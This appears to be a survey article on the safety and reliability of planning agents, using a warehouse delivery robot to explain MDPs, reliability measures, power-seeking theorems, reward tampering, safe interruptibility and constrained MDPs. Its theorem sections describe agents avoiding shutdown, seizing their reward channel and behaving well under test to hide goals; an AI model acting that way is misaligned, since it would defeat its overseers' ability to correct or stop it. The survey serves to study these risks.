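# Safety and reliability of autonomous planning agents trained with reinforcement learning or neuro-symbolic methods

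## What planning agents are, and what safety and reliability mean for them

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal that no single action can reach. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots, spacecraft schedulers and software assistants that book a whole trip from one typed request. Some planning agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to good results, a method known as reinforcement learning. Others use an explicit, symbolic description of the world to search for a sequence that reaches the goal. Neuro-symbolic agents combine learning with symbolic methods by pairing a neural network with a planner, a logic or a rule set. All of these agents may act many times between human checks, so an early mistake can affect later actions before anyone notices it.

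The running example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. It waits at a dock and must take a parcel from aisle 7 to the packing table. People walk about, its battery drains, and other robots sometimes block the way.

### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (where the robot is, what it carries, how full the battery is), actions (move one cell, lift, put down, charge, wait), transition probabilities (a move succeeds 98 times in 100, otherwise the wheels slip) and rewards (one point for each parcel on the packing table). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The rule by which the robot picks an action in each state is its policy, written π. A good policy has a high expected discounted return:

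$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here s₀ is the starting state, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over all random outcomes.

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends and favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the objective counts. If a task has a fixed last step, the horizon is that step. Otherwise the discount factor sets the horizon, and rewards fade out over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Suppose the robot takes one step a second and parks a pallet that will block an emergency exit ten minutes later. Even if the reward includes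 a penalty for blocked exits, the penalty counts in the parking decision for only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%, of its size.

The return is also an average, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Say the designer subtracts 100 points for a collision. A shortcut through the staff walkway raises deliveries from 20 to 22 an hour and causes a collision in one hour out of a hundred. The expected score is 22 − 1 = 21 with the shortcut and 20 without it, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. (A constrained MDP, which keeps costs apart from rewards and caps them, is the usual repair.)

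An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but a real robot has only a camera and a few distance sensors. A partially observable MDP is more realistic. In this model, the agent must maintain a probability distribution over possible states. Murphy calls solving this problem exactly "wildly intractable", and engineers use approximations, such as giving the policy the last few camera frames.

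### Where the plan comes from

The robot can learn without any model of the warehouse. In Q-learning it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it corrects the estimate by a small fraction η of the error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

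It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the return.

Neither method produces a written route to aisle 7. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that search researchers call a policy a contingency plan. The description is fair because a policy gives an action for every situation, but those actions are stored as numbers in a network. To find out what the robot does at a blocked aisle, an inspector generally has to put it in front of one or simulate it. Learning also carries a risk, because a common exploration rule has the agent take a random action in a small share of its steps. This is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous near a person with a trolley.

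Model-based reinforcement learning gives an agent a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, so that it can search for a plan before it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had an exact world model because its programmers supplied the rules. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, a tree search used those estimates to look ahead, and the search results became training data for the network. Its successor, MuZero, searched with a learned model that predicted rewards, values and good moves instead of using the rules. A search through exact rules can stop too early or misjudge a position, but a search through a learned model can also choose a plan that works only in the model. For example, a robot that learned its model on dry floors can plan a fast turn that makes it skid on a wet one.

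Symbolic planning starts from the other end, with facts and rules that a person has written down. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In it, the robot's act of lifting a parcel could look like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?r - robot ?p - parcel ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?x) (at ?p ?x) (empty ?r))
  :effect (and (holding ?r ?p)
               (not (at ?p ?x))
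               (not (empty ?r))))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The robot and the parcel must be in the same place, and the robot must be carrying nothing. The effects are the facts that the action changes. The robot now holds the parcel, the parcel no longer lies in that place, and the robot is no longer empty. With two similar entries for driving and putting down, a planner can search for a sequence that ends with the parcel on the packing table, such as drive, pick up, drive, put down. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid in the stated model, and anyone can check such a plan line by line before the robot moves. However, if the file doesn't mention people, a plan that drives the robot through a group of them can still be valid in the model.

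Almost all real robots have to work out facts from sensor data, which is one reason to build neuro-symbolic agents. In the warehouse, a neural network might turn camera images into facts such as "parcel 12 is in aisle 7", a symbolic planner might order the errands, and a learned policy might steer the wheels. A final component, called a shield, can use explicit rules to block forbidden actions. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A layer that checks each action against a formal specification enforces compliance, whereas rewards and penalties only encourage it, and an agent can trade them off, as the robot did with its shortcut.

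The guarantees of such a layer depend on whether its symbols mean what the designer thinks they mean. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same decision, the network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly every time. The error appears only when someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The vehicle then drives at a pedestrian because the rules allow it to cross what the network has labeled a red light.

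In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. The model receives a text description of the task and writes a next step, such as a web search or a command to the warehouse software. A surrounding program carries out the step, appends the result to the text, and repeats the cycle. These agents overlap with both reinforcement-learning and neuro-symbolic agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that developers once had to refine language models on human demonstrations and can now train them on rewards alone, including for work as agents. Some language models are also neuro-symbolic because they call symbolic solvers and proof checkers as tools. Comparisons between "reinforcement learning" and "language models" are therefore usually between a small network trained from scratch in one environment and a large one trained on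 much of the internet and then with reinforcement learning, so the training method is only one of several differences between them.

### Safety and reliability

Safety here means that the agent causes no unacceptable harm and breaks no rule its operators require it to follow. Reliability is how dependably the agent behaves, which depends on how predictable its failures are as well as how often it succeeds. For example, two robots may both deliver 90% of their parcels. If one always fails on parcels over 20 kilos, the warehouse can send those by hand, but if the other fails on a random tenth, somebody has to watch it all day.

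In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control handle reliability, and split it into four dimensions with a set of measures for each.

Consistency is the degree to which an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, the score on one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, and three in five score 0.04. None in five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. Other measures compare the actions taken, their order and the resources used.

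Robustness is how much of an agent's performance survives a disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the success rate with the disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1. Their disturbances are technical faults, harmless changes in data formats and tools, and instructions reworded without a change of meaning. For the robot, dim light and a wet floor would also count.

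Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, and its confidence should be higher on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. This dimension is hard to apply to many older agents because their trained policies output an action without a confidence estimate.

The fourth dimension is bounded severity of failure. Its score is one minus the product of the probability that a task involves a violation and the average severity of the violations. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues call this dimension "safety", but say they use the word narrowly. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. The dimension's own score can also hide severe failures. A robot that scrapes a shelf in 8%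 of its runs (weight 0.25) scores 0.98, and so does a robot that runs into a person in 2% of them (weight 1).

An agent that never failed would be trivially consistent and robust, so measuring those properties separately would be redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. That seems right, and the example of the two robots at 90% shows why. A stronger objection is that consistency is not always desirable, for example when someone wants ten different ideas. But a machine that moves heavy objects near people can hardly be tested unless its behaviour is repeatable.

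A reliable agent can still be unsafe. The robot that cuts through the staff walkway may take the same route on every run, cope with dim light and reordered shelves, and report a well-founded 99% confidence that the parcel will arrive. It can even get a perfect severity score if nobody listed the walkway as something to check. It would then be reliable on all four measures while endangering the staff. Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while it pursues goals its user never intended. An agent can also be unreliable but safe, such as a robot that freezes at every shadow in a place where standing still is harmless.

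### The arithmetic of long tasks

Reliability is especially difficult for planning agents because the success probabilities of their steps multiply. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
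|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive, in which the longest task an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its chance of success at each step. When p is already high, small gains make much longer tasks feasible. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, for example, makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The risk of harm also compounds over steps. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a safety rule at each step, it has a 63% chance of breaking one at least once in 10,000 steps.

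This formula is a reasonable first approximation for real agents. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs of language-model agents, geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held steady up to a certain task length and then fell. But the formula assumes that steps are independent, that the error rate is constant and that agents don't repair their mistakes, and each of these assumptions can fail.

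Repair is the most useful exception. Suppose the robot errs on 1% of its steps but notices and undoes nine errors in ten. Its effective success per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and a 100-step errand now succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a language model and sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has only one rival, it wins with probability

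$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle correctly is about 99%, and the system did solve it without an error. The method requires steps that someone has defined in advance and errors that differ from one sample to the next. It cannot undo an action the agent has already taken, such as a robot dropping a parcel.

An agent's earlier errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect. The reason may be the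 training, or that these models were no longer shown their earlier reasoning; the experiment does not separate the two.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant failure rate, which means that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. If so, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls.

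Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that such curves cannot show this, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. If half the tasks have a success rate of 0.999 per step and the other half 0.98, overall success is 52% at 100 steps and 42% at 200. If all tasks had the same constant risk, success at 200 steps would be 0.52 squared, or 27%. The risk therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Under further assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a falling risk from a mix of easy and hard tasks, and in Zhao's reanalysis they gave no support to a falling risk. Zhao's objection to the curves seems sound, but it doesn't settle whether the risk within a task rises, falls or stays constant.

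Several kinds of evidence about planning agents exist, and none covers the whole question. A theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, but does not establish whether a particular robot meets them. Experiments on trained agents can show that a failure happens and sometimes why, though not how often it will happen elsewhere. Head-to-head comparisons rank particular systems on particular tasks. Deployment records cover real conditions and exposure, usually with human supervision and on selected routes. Incident reports show that something can go wrong outside the laboratory, but almost never how many runs occurred without incident.

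## What theorems say about agents that optimise over long horizons

A delivery robot can't deliver anything while it is switched off, and nearly any other task also requires the agent to be running. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that an intelligent agent will usually achieve its final goal better, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, keeps its goal and gathers resources. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals. If the argument is right, an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Several researchers have tried to turn this informal argument into theorems.

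### A choice between shutdown and three end states

Suppose the warehouse robot stands at a junction. It can enter a cupboard, where it shuts down for good, or a hall, from which it must move on to one of three bays and stay there. The designer has drawn the reward for each step spent in each place independently from the same continuous distribution.

A far-sighted robot's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Each of the four final places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the cupboard is best in one case out of four and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other three. With n bays instead of three, the best policy avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases.

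The horizon matters here. If the rewards lie uniformly between 0 and 1, the best policy avoids shutdown with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0 the robot compares only the next two places, the cupboard and the hall, and avoids shutdown half the time. With γ = 0.99 the figure is almost 75%.

### The theorem on optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

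$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V*_R(s, γ) is the return of the best policy for reward function R, starting in state s, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the warehouse example with uniform rewards, the cupboard has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4.

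The theorem does not require random rewards, because it compares the different ways of assigning a reward function's values to states. If the four final places have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. Six put the 4 in the cupboard and 18 put it in a bay. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, it is true for at least as many arrangements as it is false for, so "most" can mean as little as half.

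They proved that, for any discount factor, if one action opens up a set of possible futures that contains a relabelled copy of the futures another action opens up, and the agent can reach each set only through its own action, then the action with more futures is optimal for most reward functions, in the sense just given. Few environments are that symmetrical. A further theorem requires less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more final states and loops to stay in. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions when there are other places to stay. In Pac-Man, for example, the optimal policy for most reward functions doesn't walk straight into a ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's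 score.

An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal, so the result is not a tautology. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal in only a third of cases, because the more powerful state is a detour for most rewards.

The result by Turner and colleagues applies only if the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and the agent's policy is optimal. They write that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards, which counting arrangements of rewards does not account for.

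### Real rewards are not shuffled

The most serious objection builds on that last point. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that what an agent would do if its values were rearranged reveals little about what it will do with the values it has. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the road, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that the person came close to being a criminal. An agent's values come from its training, which the theorem doesn't model.

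Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one divides the environment into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. In the warehouse, the designer could split the cupboard into 100 parking spots. If all 103 final places have independent rewards, the best policy stays out of the cupboard in only 3 cases out of 103. It is hard to believe that this trick would solve the problem, so counting reward functions is probably not a good guide to behaviour.

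The second reading seems right. But Dreamland would not help with a robot that earns a point per parcel, since it earns nothing in any of the 100 parking spots. This case points to a part of the argument that doesn't depend on counting. Suppose the robot delivers 20 parcels an hour, staff will switch it off for an hour starting in ten minutes, and a 30-second detour now would put it out of their reach. Without discounting, the robot would lose 20 points from the shutdown and about 0.17 from the detour, so the optimal policy takes the detour. With γ = 0.99 per second, it would lose about 0.001 points from the shutdown and about 0.14 from the detour, so it carries on working. But if the same detour is still available a minute before the shutdown, taking it is optimal again. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to prepare for a distant shutdown but not the incentive to avoid an imminent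 one.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are drawn at random. These desires are over whole courses of events, including how the agent got to the outcome. In a single choice between two acts, neither act is then more likely to be rational than the other. However, Gallow finds three biases in such an agent. It leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many decisions, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last bias agrees with the warehouse example, where three of the four possible plans go through the hall.

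A bias towards having more choices later can still lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is "mostly false". Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

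*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a narrower claim. It compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation, and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, and so has the one lottery available to a destroyed agent along with any others its actions make possible.

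However, real options rarely contain one another like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. When Tarsney swaps outcomes with one another, as Turner and colleagues do with states, he can show only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. He also proves that, without information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank all the options it might face. He expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a warehouse robot does not have.

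### From optimal policies to trained ones

A trained policy is seldom optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards it receives, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If more changes redirect it towards outcomes that keep options open than away from them, it will choose those outcomes under most parameter settings. The paper applies this result to several kinds of decision-making, including policies learned in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

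Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, added a simple model of training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that this can be any goal for which its behaviour in training is optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end.

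Suppose the agent is now in a new place, where it can shut down or continue, and has learned a goal under which shutdown is best. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives a new goal under which shutdown is no longer best. The swap changes nothing the agent encountered in training, so the new goal fits the training data just as well. If there are n states that the agent could visit repeatedly, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the warehouse example.

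Krakovna and Kramar assume a finite environment, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, an agent that cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and a learned goal picked at random from all those consistent with training. The result depends mostly on the random pick. In CoinRun, agents ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere, which looks more like a preference for a simple rule than a random draw. The proof also assumes that the agent never experienced shutdown in training. A developer who regularly switches the agent off during training and rewards it for complying breaks that assumption, though the agent may still learn to comply only in similar situations.

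Researchers disagree about how far such training would help. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers the possibility that it isn't very hard to train systems not to seek power if one actually tries, which evolution did not do with humans. He still expects systems that plan strategically for problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that a policy with a misaligned goal would behave well as long as it predicted penalties for misbehaviour, and that the resulting high reward would reinforce the misaligned goal.

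Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the mistakes of simple agents. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This chat answer is some evidence about what the model understands, but weak evidence about what an agent will do after long training on rewards. Incidents with language-model agents also give reason for caution.

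Turner has since argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that reward changes a policy during training but need not become the policy's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, applies this caution to the theorems and calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

The theorems show that an agent's best plan includes preventing its own shutdown if it pursues an objective that it can serve only while running, counts rewards far enough ahead, predicts that people may switch it off, and can easily stop them. They do not show how many trained agents meet these conditions.

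*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes proofs that an agent must retain information about what its actions lead to if it does nearly as well as possible, on average, over certain families of long-horizon tasks. One-step goals don't require this information. A thermostat, for example, can meet its goal without it. The proofs cover only distinctions that the tasks depend on, so a robot's good performance at delivering parcels does not establish that it has any representation of its off switch.

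### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) made a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, about an agent that must learn what its goal is. Suppose the warehouse robot receives a point whenever a scanner above the packing table reads a parcel label. All its experience fits both the hypothesis that points come from parcels on the table and the hypothesis that they come from scanner readings. No ordinary delivery can distinguish the two, but the robot could test them by holding a loose label under the scanner.

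Suppose the robot gives up one parcel to run this test. If readings are what earn points, it can then collect a point a second instead of 20 an hour. Even if the robot gives that hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the test is worth running once the robot counts rewards more than about 100 seconds beyond it. If the test works, the best long-term plan is to keep the scanner reading labels and to stop anyone from interfering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would then devote ever more resources to securing its reward, competing with people for energy and much else.

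The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding things out.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
- With a rich enough set of actions, it probably has some way to intervene, unless theory rules this out.
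- It can beat less capable opponents, including people, when winning is possible.

The paper describes nearly all of these as open to dispute. Turner's point about reward applies to the whole argument, because many agents do not form hypotheses about where their reward comes from. Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded reward, so if the robot never happens to hold a label under the scanner, training never strengthens that behaviour. This reply works best for simple model-free learners. It is weaker for an agent that plans with a world model that includes the scanner, because it can find the trick by search without having tried it.

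One can also reply by rejecting particular assumptions. Guards and alarms can make the agent lose a lot of reward by running the test. An agent that imitates people has no reward to take over, and an agent with a short enough horizon gains too little from the test. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne themselves discuss imitation and short horizons as possible solutions. In experiments, simpler agents have scored points in unintended ways, but no experiment has shown the full sequence, from an agent forming a hypothesis about the reward channel to permanently defending that channel.

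### A proposal to prohibit some long-term planners

In 2024 Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published a policy article in *Science*, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Regulators would estimate the resources, such as computing power, needed to build a dangerous one, and developers would have to report when they hold those resources.

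Their case rests on a problem with testing. A capable agent that can tell a test from real use has a reason to behave well in the test, so passing is weak evidence of safety. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control, the test is dangerous. They think no test of such an agent could supply the evidence of safety that regulators can demand before most products are released.

The dilemma is serious, but it assumes that the agent has a long-term goal worth hiding. Thorstad argues that the current level of concern about existential risk in policy debates needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking has not been strong enough. A supporter of the proposal could answer that a credible risk is enough to justify a precaution, since a mistake might be irreversible.

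The definition also has practical difficulties. The horizon is easy to determine when a designer sets a discount factor, but no single number gives the horizon of a language model trained partly on human text and partly on rewards. A loose definition could cover a harmless spacecraft scheduler that plans months ahead, so the capability threshold would have to exclude it. A threshold based on computing power would need constant revision as training became more efficient. These difficulties do not refute the testing argument, but they make the prohibition much harder to apply.

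### Learning not to resist interruption

A designer can change how an agent learns instead of prohibiting certain actions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong took this approach in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their paper, an interruption occurs when a person overrides the agent's policy and makes it do something else. The danger is that the agent treats interruptions as part of its task and learns to avoid the places where they happen.

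Suppose the robot can fetch either a near parcel worth 6 points or a far one worth 10. The far route goes through a crossing where staff send the robot back half the time, in which case it earns nothing. If staff never sent it back, it should fetch the far parcel.

Sarsa uses the same update as Q-learning, except that it replaces the highest estimate in the next state s′ with Q(s′, a′), the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes there. At the crossing, staff force a′ to be "turn back" half the time. Without discounting, the estimate for the far route settles at 5, below the 6 for the near one, so the robot learns to avoid the crossing.

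Q-learning uses only the value of the best action at the crossing. That action is to go on, which is worth 10, so the estimate for the far route stays at 10 however often staff intervene. Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another. Orseau and Armstrong proved that it is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if no further interruptions were coming. Sarsa's bias disappears with a small modification, in which the update draws a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action that staff forced.

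The guarantee holds in the limit of endless exploration, so people must not interrupt so often that the agent stops learning about the rest of its task. It also depends on how the interruption is modelled. Suppose staff cut the power instead of overriding the action. The robot then chooses "go on" and half the time lands in a state called "off", which gives no reward. Q-learning now assigns going on a value of 5, and the robot avoids the crossing, as it did with Sarsa. The result also does not cover an agent that searches a world model in which a person with a switch is just another obstacle. Orseau and Armstrong removed a bias that interruptions introduce into learning, but not the incentive to stay on that the power-seeking theorems describe.

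### Agents without a preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has tried to remove that incentive directly. He proposes that an agent should have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. The robot would rather deliver ten parcels than five before a noon shutdown, but it would have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at six, however many parcels it could deliver in the extra hours.

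Ordinary rewards do not train an agent to vary the length of its runs at random, since a longer run usually brings in more points. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2024) presents a reward function that does. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and its reward for a run shrinks each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. With a factor of 0.9 per repetition, for example, a fourth long run in a row would receive about 73% of the normal reward. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many points as possible within each length.

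The experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves from square to square and collects coins. Each episode ended in a shutdown after a set number of moves, unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed it. Agents trained only to collect coins learned to choose whichever episode length offered more coins. Agents trained with the new reward chose between the lengths nearly at random and still collected close to the maximum for each, so the training made them only slightly less useful.

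Thornley argues that an agent can press the delay button half the time and still accept shutdown, because choosing at random is a sign of having no preference, and an agent with no preference will not give up anything to change when it stops. In real use, resisting shutdown usually takes effort or resources, so such an agent would let it happen. The claim that it would not resist rests on a philosophical argument about how the agent would handle risks and losses. The gridworld experiments measured random choice and coins collected, on boards where no person tried to switch the agent off.

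## What can be proved about constraints and shields

Orseau, Armstrong and Thornley change how an agent learns. A designer can also leave the agent's objective alone and limit its actions. Constrained optimisation limits the harm a policy causes, usually on average. A shield is stricter and blocks any action that could break a stated rule. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, but the proofs apply to a model of the world, so the guarantees depend on that model being accurate.

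### A price on harm

The constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, gives each action a cost besides its reward and sets a limit d on the total cost. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

In the warehouse, the shortcut through the staff walkway gives 22 deliveries an hour and one collision in 100 hours. The long way gives 20 deliveries an hour and no collisions. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is one collision in 1,000 hours, then d = 0.001. The shortcut's cost is 0.01 an hour, ten times the limit. Because the designer sets the limit directly, they no longer have to guess how many deliveries a collision is worth.

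Most learning algorithms can only maximise a reward, so the usual method turns the limit into a penalty. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that is never negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The worst case for a policy π is the lowest value L can take over all λ ≥ 0. If π is within the limit, this value is J(π), reached at λ = 0. If π breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ increases. The policy with the best worst case therefore solves the original problem.

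For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. Maximising L is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is r − λc, so λ is the price of one unit of cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, derive the update for the price from the slope of this function:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

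Here η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when there is slack.

Suppose λ starts at 100, the collision penalty from the earlier example, and η is 10,000. The robot takes the shortcut, as before. The shortcut's cost is 0.009 over the limit, so λ rises by 90, to 190. The shortcut still scores 22 − 0.01 × 190 = 20.1, just above the long way's 20, so the robot takes it again and λ rises to 280. Now the shortcut scores only 19.2, and the robot switches to the long way. The long way's cost is 0.001 under the limit, so λ falls by 10 each round until it is below 200, when the shortcut scores higher again and the cycle restarts. From then on, the robot takes the shortcut in one round out of ten.

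The collision rate averaged over the cycle is exactly 0.001. The best policy for this problem takes the shortcut at random in a tenth of the hours and delivers 20.2 parcels an hour. Altman proved that if any policy meets the limits, a finite constrained MDP has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, but that this policy may have to choose at random. This is an odd result for safety, since the robot takes as much risk as the limit allows.

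The example also shows that the method can be unsafe during training, because λ rises only after the robot exceeds the limit. If training stops in the wrong round, the robot keeps a policy with ten times the permitted collision rate. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list frequent violations during training among the method's drawbacks, along with slow convergence and sensitivity to the starting value and step size of λ. Real algorithms must also estimate the collision rate from recent runs. Ten hours on the shortcut have a 90% chance of containing no collision, in which case λ would fall even though the policy is over the limit.

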